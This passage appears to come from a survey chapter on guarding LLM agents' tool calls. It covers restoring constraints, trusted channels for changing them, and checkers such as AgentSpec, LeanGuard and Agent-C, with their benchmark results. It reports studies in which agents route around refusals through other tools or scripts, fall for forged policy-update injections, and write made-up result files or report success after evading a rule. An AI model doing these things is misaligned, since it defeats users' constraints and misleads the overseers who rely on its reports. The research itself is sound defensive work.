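1. Extraction. When the user first asks for the deletion, a model records the scope (this file), the trigger (deleting it) and the constraint (back it up first). It also writes a rule that names the two tools, their order and the file. The software rejects the rule if it doesn't match the tools that the agent actually has.
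2. Restoration. When the user resumes the task, a model compares the request with the stored records. It selects those whose scope and trigger both match, and the software adds them to the request.
3. Audit. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code checks it against the selected rules. If the agent tries to delete the file without a backup, the code makes the backup itself and then checks the deletion again. A backup of some other file doesn't count. If the backup fails, the code blocks the deletion.

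The audit treats outright bans differently. If the user has said "Never delete audit.log", the code blocks the deletion at once, and no preparatory step can make it acceptable.

In the long-history condition that omitted the constraint, GPT-5.5 with STAR-Guard completed no tasks unsafely. Its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, so the system did more than block risky tasks. Weaker models still sometimes completed tasks unsafely. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did so in 7.2% of tasks, down from 25.0%.

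Shen and colleagues tested the layers separately on Qwen3.5-4B and compared them with simpler methods.

| Defence | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Keyword search of the history | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Restoration only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Audit only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Full STAR-Guard | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The general reminder was an instruction to recover and follow every requirement that was still valid, but it didn't name any. It lowered the GHOST rate only from 27.8% to 23.3%, and its results varied by about four percentage points between runs, so the benefit may be smaller. When the user's request repeated the constraint, the same model completed only 2.5% of tasks unsafely. A reminder should therefore state the constraint itself, which requires the harness to identify which one applies.

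Shen and colleagues present the two layers as complementary, partly because even a small remaining chance of a violation adds up over a long deployment. Their results support the audit more strongly than restoration. The audit alone prevented nearly as many unsafe completions as the full system, and adding restoration mainly helped the agent finish more tasks. The audit still depends on the extraction step, so neither layer covers a constraint that the model fails to record.

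The benchmark also favors this design. Every scenario contains one constraint, always a step that has to come before a sensitive action, and the chat in between is unrelated to the task. The matching model rarely had to choose between similar constraints, though it would have to after months of use. SCARBench doesn't test outright bans, although STAR-Guard supports them.

### Who can change a constraint

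All four methods put text into the context, and nothing in the text proves who wrote it. A model receives the owner's real change of mind and a forged one as the same kind of input. Chen tested how much this weakens pinning, using 60 episodes per condition. A tool result containing a notice that the policy no longer applied caused violations in only 2% of episodes once compaction had summarised the notice. A recent message disguised as a policy update from the operator raised the violation rate from 0% to 17%.

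Chen then added wording to the pinned rule saying that nothing in the conversation or in tool results could override it. Violations fell to 10%, a difference of about four episodes, which could be due to chance. If such wording worked perfectly, the agent would also ignore genuine changes announced in its context, so the owner could no longer lift her own constraint by telling the agent.

Chen concludes that genuine changes to constraints need a trusted channel outside the text that the model reads. A settings page could provide one. When the owner removes a constraint there, the harness deletes it from the buffer, so it doesn't appear in the next context. The agent never has to judge whether an announced change is authentic, so the pinned text can include the true statement that no message will change it.

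Santos-Grueiro applies the same principle to new policies. A policy's authority comes from how it reached the harness, such as through an authenticated account or the user's explicit confirmation. Labeling a document a "system policy" doesn't make it trusted. A model may help rank policies by relevance, but in this design it can't give a text authority.

In a chat, the harness already knows which messages came through the user's own account, so it could accept changes to constraints from those messages without a settings page. But people paste emails and documents into their messages, so an extractor that reads only user messages could still store an instruction planted in a pasted email. Asking the user to confirm any change that loosens a constraint, using a button the agent can't press, would remove most of this risk.

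Sending reminders as user messages may improve compliance, but it also makes the user role a less reliable sign of authority, because the agent receives "user" messages that the user never wrote. A harness that does this should keep its own record of who wrote each message.

### Revoked constraints

Restoring a constraint that the user has withdrawn can be worse than restoring nothing. Zhu and Yuan gave seven models five conversations each in which the user revoked or changed a constraint. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old constraint in 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers inserted an outdated list of active constraints, the models followed the old constraint in 26 of 35 cases (74.3%). With an updated list, they followed it in none.

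Wang and colleagues' extractor could cause this problem, since its software only adds to the registry. If the user says "always show me the draft first" and later "you can send these without asking", the first instruction comes back after every compaction. STAR-Guard's extraction prompt likewise has an output for a new constraint but none for a withdrawn one. The consequences are worse in STAR-Guard, because its audit would keep blocking the action in code even if the agent understood the change.

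An updated list can also help when models struggle to drop revoked constraints. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) tested a model with about 8 billion parameters in programming conversations of up to eight turns. The model sometimes kept following requirements the user had withdrawn, and did so much more often when there were many constraints. The problem appeared as soon as the user revoked a requirement, so a long conversation wasn't the cause. A ledger that listed only the constraints still in force eliminated the observed relapses, and even a one-sentence note that a requirement no longer applied had a measurable effect.

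It is hard to tell whether a model is still obeying a prohibition after it has been revoked. *When Instructions Change* (2026) gives the example of a ban on the first person. Once the user lifts it, a reply without "I" may mean that the model is still obeying the ban, or just that it had no reason to use the word. The paper therefore excludes such constraints when it measures obedience to revoked instructions. Safety constraints present the same problem. If the owner lifts her ban on deletions and the assistant deletes nothing, she can't easily tell whether it found nothing to delete or is still following the old rule. A test has to include a request that the agent can complete only by doing what was once forbidden.

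Many changes affect only part of an instruction. Suppose the owner approves the deletion of 43 newsletters and then says that she wants to keep the ones about cooking. Cancelling the whole approval would force her to go through the list again, while leaving it in place would let the agent delete mail she wants. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) store each permission with what it depends on, as a series of versions. When an instruction changes, the software withdraws only the permissions that depended on the changed part. It then works out the smallest set of approvals or facts the agent still needs before it can act. In their tests on two tasks with three models, this improved both safety and task success.

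### Vague and conflicting constraints

A vague constraint is still vague when it is restored word for word after compaction. For example, "Clean up my Gmail, but keep anything important" doesn't specify which emails are important. An extractor that rewrites this constraint in one sentence may replace "anything important" with a specific criterion, such as "keep emails from contacts", without notifying the user. Wang and colleagues' extractor stores a quotation beside each sentence, so a person could at least compare the two.

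*AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. By its criteria, if "clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, the agent should ask which the user wants or present the options. Silently choosing one counts as a failure even if the guess is reasonable. When two requirements contradict each other, the agent should explain why it can't satisfy both and ask for clarification.

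A harness that stores constraints can ask about conflicting instructions early, while the user is still there and remembers what she meant. If she has said "never delete anything from clients" and now asks the agent to delete everything older than five years, the extractor could compare the two instructions before storing the second. If the harness waits until the agent proposes a deletion, it may have to ask her at midnight or leave the work unfinished until morning.

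Some conflicts between instructions appear only when the agent acts. Always following the newest instruction is risky, because the user may have forgotten the older one or may not have meant to override it. STAR-Guard prioritizes blocking, so a ban overrides a rule that would allow the same action after a preparatory step. This protects the client emails in the example, but the harness should also show the owner which of her two instructions it followed, since she may have meant the other.

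## Checking each tool call against written rules

Restoring a constraint doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it, so a harness can also check each action in code, as STAR-Guard's audit does.

### Pausing a call before it runs

The harness can intercept a tool call before it has any effect. The check has four steps:

1. The harness pauses the call and reads the tool's name and arguments, such as a request to move message 305 to the trash.
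2. It collects the facts that the rules need, such as whether the owner has approved this deletion.
3. It evaluates the rules on the call and these facts.
4. It carries out the verdict, for example by running the call or refusing it.

The facts in step 2 have to come from somewhere the agent can't write to. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker for customer-service agents that takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events. It treats the proposed call as unverified data. If a planted note leads the agent to conclude wrongly that the customer has agreed to a charge, the checker finds no record of the agreement and refuses the call.

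Checking tool calls is effective only if no consequential action can bypass the check, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines it as ensuring that all ways to perform an operation face a security check. Sankar and colleagues proved mathematically that their checker allows a call only if the written policy does, but this protects the customer only if every consequential call goes through the checker and the recorded facts are correct.

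The condition can fail in ordinary ways. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that hiding a tool from the model achieves little if the harness would still run a call to it. A call might also change between the check and its execution. To prevent this, the design in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) computes a digital fingerprint of the approved call and refuses to run anything that doesn't match it. The agent must also be unable to alter the checker or the code that runs approved calls, as *Agenra* (2026) states explicitly. Even with these protections, the checker can enforce only the rules that have been written.

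### AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. A rule has three working parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a particular tool call, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests written as ordinary program functions. The enforcement action happens if every predicate is true.

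The inbox assistant's approval constraint fits in one rule:

```
rule @approved_deletions_only
trigger move_to_trash
check !is_approved
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The function `is_approved` takes the message's identifier from the call and looks for it in *A*, the harness's set of approved deletions. The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the owner has approved only message 212, a newsletter.

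- The assistant proposes to trash message 212. `is_approved` returns true, so `!is_approved` is false. The rule doesn't apply and the deletion runs.
- The assistant proposes to trash message 305, a letter from the owner's landlord. `is_approved` returns false, so the rule applies. The harness holds the call and asks the owner.

The rule covers only the tool it names. AgentSpec allows any call that activates no rule, so a second tool that empties a whole folder would need its own rule.

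LeanGuard has the opposite default. It allows a call only if all of the following hold:

- at least one applicable permit is satisfied;
- every applicable requirement is satisfied;
- no applicable prohibition is satisfied;
- no part of the evaluation failed.

The last condition covers missing facts. Suppose a rule prohibits deleting messages on a protected list, and the list fails to load. LeanGuard blocks the deletion, which engineers call failing closed. A carelessly written program would find no match and allow it.

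Blocking by default prevents legitimate work when the permits are too narrow. In one of their benchmarks, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change any. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

#### Tests in three domains

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. They first used rules they had written by hand, then rules written by OpenAI's o1.

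| Domain | Test | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 risky requests | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run | Caught 87% of risky code |
| Household robot | Ten types of hazard | No hazardous task completed; up to 79% of a type completed without rules | Caught 71% of risky cases |
| Driving | 8 scenarios with traffic violations | Prevented all 8 | Prevented 5 |

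The paper reports that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions, but the counts in its table come to 79%. It is fair to exclude two categories in which the agent ran code without the flaw it had been asked to produce, and doing so raises the figure to 91%. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. The code test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often AgentSpec would wrongly block normal work. The robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

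The hand-written rules came from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. The results therefore show that the language can express many kinds of rule and that the software enforces them, but they provide little evidence of how well the rules handle risks that their writers didn't anticipate.

The checks are fast. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the code agent, which ran for 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot agent, which ran for 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude the time a person takes to answer or a model takes to reconsider.

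Some of the rules written by o1 were too narrow, and others were too broad. When the examples named certain sensitive system files, the rule protected those files but missed similar ones. A rule against harmful spills banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The paper describes 95.56% as the share of risky robot cases that these rules stopped, but elsewhere it calls the same figure precision, meaning the share of blocked cases that really were risky. The relevant figure for missed hazards is the recall of 71%, which is the share of risky cases that the rules blocked. Newer models probably write better rules, but a person would still need to review them, because a rule that is too narrow gives no sign of it until it fails to block something risky.

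### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

A rule written for one harness usually has to be rewritten for another. In June 2026, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, an open format that lets different harnesses use the same rules. It defines eight points where rules can be checked: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, at the final output, and when the agent shuts down. It defines no separate points for memory writes or messages to other agents, so the tool-call checks cover these only if the agent makes them through tools.

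At each point, the software assembles a standard record called the policy input. For the proposed deletion of message 305, it could contain:

- the intervention point, here "before a tool call";
- the policy target, here the call's arguments, including the number 305;
- a snapshot of the wider situation, such as who the user is, what the agent has done and which deletions the owner has approved;
- annotations, which are findings from classifiers or other models, for example that the message looks like a legal document;
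- information about the tool, such as its name and the sensitivity of the data it may handle.

A policy engine then applies the written rules to this record and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. The harness carries out the verdict and can also redact content. This separates an uncertain judgment from the decision based on it. A classifier may be wrong about the legal document, but a written rule that an auditor can read determines whether its finding leads to a warning or a refusal. The specification defines a separate procedure for failing closed if the policy, an annotation or the verdict can't be processed.

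In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent may not write to anyone outside the company. One file specifies that this rule is checked before a tool call, and harnesses in Python and Node load the same file and produce the same verdict.

The specification keeps no memory between checks, so the harness must put any session information a rule needs into the snapshot. The harness therefore still needs its own record of the owner's approvals. Microsoft's announcement reports no tests of how many violations the system prevents or how many legitimate calls it blocks, so the system's main demonstrated benefit is portability.

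### What 48 blocked attacks can show

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) presents an open-source layer that intercepts tool calls and works with 14 agent frameworks. The layer extracts all text from a call's arguments, including deeply nested ones, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as malicious database commands. It then applies any rules the operator has written, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A hold pauses the agent for up to five minutes.

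AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

The perfect score is weak evidence because Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks from documented techniques, and the patterns target the same kinds. A random sample of real attacks would be more informative, but even then a system that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48. An attacker who knows the patterns can also look for an attack they don't match. The researchers acknowledge that the system may miss new variants and doesn't cover calls made outside the software it instruments.

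The rate of false blocks depends on the agent's task. All six wrongly blocked calls were database queries with an "or" condition, so an agent that runs many such queries would have a rate far above 1.2%.

Pattern matching is also little help in enforcing a constraint that the agent has lost. A request to trash message 305 contains no suspicious text, and it is wrong only because the owner hasn't approved it. AEGIS would need a rule from the operator and a record of the owner's approvals to stop it.

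### Block, repair, ask or stop

Once a check finds a violation, the harness can respond in several ways. The table applies four of them to message 305.

| Response | What the harness does | What the agent tends to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the deletion and returns a message | Corrects the call, reports the refusal, retries or looks for another way |
| Repair | Adds the message to a list of suggestions instead | Carries on, possibly believing that the message is gone |
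| Ask | Holds the deletion until the owner answers | Waits, then continues with her answer |
| Stop | Ends the run | Nothing more, so the rest of the inbox stays unsorted |

When a tool call violates a rule, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, or run a predefined action. It can also block the call, tell the model which rule it violated, and have it choose another action.

#### After a block

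Coding agents rarely give up when something blocks them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 of them under strict limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. The agents saw these limits only as ordinary system errors. On 82 tasks that remained solvable, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that ended early hardly changed (2.4% and 2.7%). More runs ran out of time or produced wrong solutions. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, the median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a blocked tool from source.

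Those workarounds stayed within the limits because the operating system enforced the limits on every program the agent started. Persistence becomes dangerous when a rule blocks one route to a forbidden result but leaves another open. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Denial to Detour*, using 43 scenarios where the harness refused a call but a second tool could produce the same effect. Without further guidance, nine models used the second tool in 3% to 30% of runs. When the refusal also contained a tip such as "if this tool is unavailable, that one can do it", seven of the nine used it in 46% to 100% of runs. Tool developers write such tips to help agents recover from technical faults, but the three harnesses the researchers examined present refusals and faults to the model in the same form.

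LeanGuard's hints explain how to satisfy the violated rule, for example by asking the customer to confirm. Sankar and colleagues found that agents corrected 48 actions after refusals that named the rule and gave such a hint, compared with 34 after bare refusals. These fuller refusals also raised task success for four of five models. The tips in the other study had a different effect because they point to another way of doing what the rule forbids. A good refusal of the deletion would therefore read "the owner has not approved this message; add it to the list for her to review" and mention no other tool.

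Removing the tips from refusals, while keeping them for technical faults, lowered the rate of high-risk detours in four models from 63% to 18%. Recovery from real faults barely changed, going from 83% to 82%. Lian and colleagues then had the harness record each refused effect and block any later call that would produce it. This eliminated the detours, but largely by design, because the test software had an exact definition of every forbidden effect, whereas a real harness would have to recognise the effect itself.

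An agent may also hide a failure. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), two Qwen models could not access the data for a task. One wrote a made-up result file in two of six runs, and the other did so in three of six. When the error was delivered differently, they reported the problem in all 12 runs. The samples are tiny, but the results are a reason to have the harness tell the user about refusals directly.

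#### Repairing, asking and holding

A repair lets the task continue without another attempt by the model. When an agent with 40 units left in its budget tries to spend 70, LeanGuard's repair search can reduce the amount to 40 if the task allows a smaller purchase. The search returns the new call with a proof that the policy permits it. In a replay of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument value, it found a permitted change for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The live system doesn't use the search yet. The policy may also permit a call that the user doesn't want, so the choice of acceptable changes matters as much as the proof.

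Asking a person handles cases that nobody can settle in advance, but people stop reading the questions when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or exposed files, or could have. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do. An owner who has to approve 43 deletions one at a time will probably start clicking "yes" by reflex, so the harness should show her the whole list once.

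Another option is to let the agent continue but hold the effects of its actions for later approval. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Reading a secret or sending an email can't be undone this way, so these actions still need a check beforehand. *Kairos* (2026) also holds effects for a later decision, and adds that the monitor must tell the agent when it rejects an effect. Otherwise the agent continues as if the action had happened.

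### When the arguments don't show the effect

A rule can check only what the harness passes to it. If the inbox assistant calls a tool named `move_to_trash`, the effect is clear from the call. But if it runs `python tidy.py`, the arguments contain a file name, and the deletions are inside the script.

In 77 of the 290 failure reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent's typed commands bypassed restrictions that applied only to the harness's built-in tools. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks `rm`, the usual delete command, misses a Python function that does the same thing. These counts come from reports of failures, so they don't measure how often filters work.

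Lian and colleagues reproduced the problem with real software. Their rule prohibited moving a customer file into a folder whose contents an outside company collects every night, but it covered only the "move" tool. When the refusal message suggested using the "write" tool, gpt-4o-mini put the file in the folder in 9 of 10 runs, each time with a "copy" tool that neither the rule nor the message had mentioned. It then told the user that the task had succeeded. Two other models often copied the file straight away, without triggering the rule. Once the rule covered every tool that could write to the folder, the file did not reach the folder in any of 60 runs.

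One response is to refuse whatever the checker can't interpret. LeanGuard blocks general typed commands for this reason. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes an add-on for OpenClaw that rejects commands that pass a string of code to another program. Refusing such commands is safe, but coding agents need them for ordinary work.

The other response is to check lower down, in the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or a network connection. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules there, so a rule about deleting files also applies to a script that the agent starts. ActPlane slowed agent workloads by 1.9%. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, because a bare system error doesn't explain how to comply. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also works at this level and can block one harmful step inside a tool call while the rest proceeds.

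Rules at this level need precise commands and file paths, which people rarely provide. Zheng and colleagues examined instruction files from 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 policies that a program could check in principle, but only 26.4% contained all the details needed. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, omits the command that runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent fill in such details, and the agent's rules can only add to the restrictions loaded before it started. An agent that misunderstands the project may still write a rule that protects the wrong thing.

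The operating system also has less information about what an action means. It can stop a program from deleting a local file, but when a mail program asks its server to delete a message, the operating system can usually detect only a network connection. The approval rule for the inbox therefore belongs in the mail program or the mail service, which can recognise a deletion whichever command caused it.

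Even a checker that can read scripts may miss the danger if it looks at one call at a time. The assistant can write `tidy.py` in one call, which deletes nothing, and run it in another, which shows only the file's name. To connect the two calls, the checker needs rules that cover earlier actions.

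## Rules about sequences of actions and the limits of enforcement

Suppose a user lets an assistant pay her bills but limits the total it can transfer to 100 a day. The assistant proposes transfers of 60, 30 and 20. A rule that checks each call separately compares each amount with 100 and allows all three, so 110 leaves the account. To catch the third transfer, the monitor has to keep a running total.

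| Proposed transfer *v* | Total so far *s* | *s* + *v* | Verdict | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | Allow | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 | Allow | 90 |
| 20 | 90 | 110 | Block | 90 |

The state is one number, *s*, which starts each day at zero. If *s* + *v* ≤ 100, the monitor allows a transfer of *v* and sets *s* to *s* + *v*. Otherwise it blocks the transfer and leaves *s* unchanged, so a later transfer of 10 could still go through.

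The monitor has to store *s* where the agent can't change it, and take the date from a clock that the agent can't set. It should also add the amount before the transfer runs. If it waited for the bank's confirmation, a transfer that timed out might go uncounted even though the money had left. For this reason, LeanGuard, the checker by Sankar and colleagues, records each call before running it and keeps counting the call if the outcome is unknown. Agents that share a limit also have to share the total. A shared total would have stopped the third of the three $40 purchases that together broke a $100 limit.

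Other constraints need a different kind of memory. To enforce "Send nothing after I revoke your access", a monitor needs a single yes-or-no flag, while "Identify the customer before opening an order" requires a record of which customers the agent has identified.

### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced Agent-C, a system for rules about the order of tool calls. A developer writes these rules in a small language with five basic forms:

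- Before: every call to tool A needs an earlier call to tool B.
- After: every call to A needs a later call to B.
- Seq: the run must contain a call to A followed by a call to B.
- Forall: every call to A must meet a condition.
- Exists: at least one call to A must meet a condition.

One of their rules for an online shop requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens her order. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, a formal language with "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). In simplified form, the translation is:

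∀*t*: call(*t*) = open order *o* ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t*: call(*t′*) = find user, and output(*t′*) = owner of *o*

Under this rule, the agent may open an order only after a user lookup has returned that order's owner. Agent-C gets the owner's identity from the shop's database through read-only functions that the tool's developer supplies.

The check happens while the model is generating the call:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments. The software checks that each argument has the right type, such as a number or a piece of text.
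2. When the call is complete, the software adds it to the record of earlier calls and translates the record into logic.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, tests whether the record is compatible with the rules. It takes into account that more calls may follow.
4. If the two are compatible, the call runs. If not, the software deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model generate another call. After a set number of failures, it puts an error message in the context.

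Deleting part of a response requires the model's probabilities for each next token, which the providers of commercial models don't fully expose. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole response and asks the model for a new one. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that supports both methods, completed 42.1% of retail tasks with partial deletion and 36.5% when the whole response was discarded. Partial deletion also used up to 54% fewer output tokens.

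#### Results and overhead

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). They compared it with using no guard, with AgentSpec, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent is following a policy written in English. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

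| Model | Guard | Shop: followed policy | Shop: completed | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
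| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The Agent-C evaluation also includes 34 tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 5 of the 17 shop tasks. With Agent-C, no model complied in any task.

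The 100% figures mean that agents never broke the rules as Kamath and colleagues had written them. The design almost guarantees this, because a call that the solver rejects never runs. The figures don't measure whether the rules captured everything the shop and the airline wanted.

The completion rates are more informative, but the scoring favours Agent-C because an unguarded agent gets no credit for a correct result it reached by a forbidden route. AgentSpec's lower scores may also partly reflect how the researchers wrote its rules, since its checks are ordinary program functions that could in principle query a database or keep a history.

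Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on ordinary tasks with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard. Agent-C made the tasks 44% longer but raised peak GPU memory by only 3%. Much of the extra time probably comes from longer conversations, since AgentSpec's checks take only milliseconds and its runs were still 23% longer than unguarded ones.

### What LeanGuard proves

Agent-C relies on a solver for every proposed call. LeanGuard, published in November 2026, uses policies written as programs in Lean, a language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Its rules can refer to the past in three ways:

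- Previous: a condition held at the last relevant event.
- Once: a matching event happened at some earlier point.
- Since: a condition has held continuously since some earlier event.

The rule "she has not withdrawn her approval since she gave it" uses the temporal operator Since. A rule can limit such operators to a time window, or to events that concern one customer or one order.

Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of such policies separately, in a standard temporal logic. They then proved that the program's verdict matches that meaning for any policy and any history. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't have to prove anything while the agent is working. The proof rules out bugs such as treating "once" as "previous".

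The proof assumes that LeanGuard receives correct facts and that no consequential call bypasses it. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. In the tests, a separate model produced these records and sometimes got them wrong.

#### Results with and without the guard

The tests used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

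| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard, refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a forbidden call took effect | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs in which a model judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

With explanations, the loss in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Sankar and colleagues point out that the zeros hold by construction. Some of the violations the judge still found involved requirements missing from the Lean policy, and others were the judge's mistakes.

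The unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. Of these, 17 broke a rule about earlier events, for example by acting on a phone line before identifying the customer. Only one of the 17 also broke a rule about the current state of the data, so a checker that kept no record of earlier events would have missed the other 16. The true number of forbidden calls may be higher, because the researchers could not check consent when they replayed these runs.

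In the guarded runs, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Sankar and colleagues sorted the violations into five categories, and one call can belong to several.

| Category | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | 572 | Changing an order that the customer has not confirmed |
| Invalid call | 551 | Using a tool that only the customer has |
| Wrong order | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer |
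| Prohibited by policy | 313 | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket |
| Wrong state | 157 | Cancelling a flight that has already left |

Software faults, not violations, caused another 72 stops.

On a separate benchmark of prompt injections, the read-only permissions that stopped most attacks also stopped most legitimate work. The exception was telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely need to change data: the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while agents completed about 75% of legitimate tasks with or without the guard. Across all domains, 289 attacks still succeeded against the guarded agents, none of them through a call that changed data. Instead, the agent told the customer something harmful, such as a false bill amount, and a check on tool calls can't prevent that.

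### "Must never happen" and "must eventually happen"

Monitors cannot enforce some constraints, however good their rules are. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it just before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation.

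"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property. Schneider's monitor for it has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In the second state, it halts the program as soon as the program tries to send a message and allows everything else.

"Every payment must eventually get a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a monitor can never detect a violation. However long the agent has waited, it could still confirm the payment in the next step. Halting the agent would only make the confirmation impossible. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the customer has received the service, but the seller can still do nothing and never provide it.

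A deadline changes what is possible, depending on how the rule measures it.

| Constraint | When a violation becomes certain | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a message after reading the file | At the attempt to send | Block the message |
| Confirm each payment within ten further actions | At the eleventh action without a confirmation | Block every action except the confirmation |
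| Confirm each payment within an hour | When the hour is over | Nothing, because it can't stop the clock |
| Confirm each payment eventually | Never | Nothing |

Agent-C's After rules run into this limit. A rule might require the agent to close every file it opens. While the agent is working, the solver finds no violation, because the agent could still close the file later. Agent-C can't make the model close the file. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error, and Kamath and colleagues' guarantee covers only runs that end normally.

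Schneider also showed that these monitors cannot exactly enforce a rule against leaking information. Whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happens. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this also blocks harmless messages.

#### Monitors that edit

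In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can suppress or insert actions as well as halt a program. They judged these monitors by soundness and transparency. A sound monitor ensures that the resulting actions always obey the policy, and a transparent one preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys it.

Whether these extra powers help depends on how strictly we read the second standard. If the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it looks at the next, and the program can attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can again enforce only safety properties. It can enforce more if it may replace a compliant run with an equivalent one.

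Their example is the San Francisco cable car, where a passenger must show her ticket either before or after boarding. Suppose she boards first. If a monitor that can only halt lets her on, she may never show the ticket, and if it stops her, it may stop someone who was about to show it. A monitor that can insert actions shows the ticket to the driver as she boards. Showing it again later does no harm.

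An edit automaton can also enforce the rule about payments and confirmations by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. But Ligatti and colleagues note that a delay can change what a program does if the program needs the result of one action before it takes the next. LLM agents usually need that result, and an agent whose payment is on hold has no receipt to confirm. Holding actions back is practical where the harness can show the agent a provisional result, as the file system YoloFS does with changes to files.

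### Three policies and what they cost

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to checks on tool calls that nobody can undo. The example throughout is an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three policies:

- P1: never email personal information to anyone who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
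- P3: send nothing after the user revokes access.

Ray's first theorem applies to checks that must stop every violation and leave every compliant run untouched. Such a check can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the check has the right kind of memory to tell when a sequence of actions breaks the policy. P2 and P3 qualify. P2 needs a running total for each recipient and day, and P3 needs one flag. The theorem assumes that the facts supplied to the check are correct.

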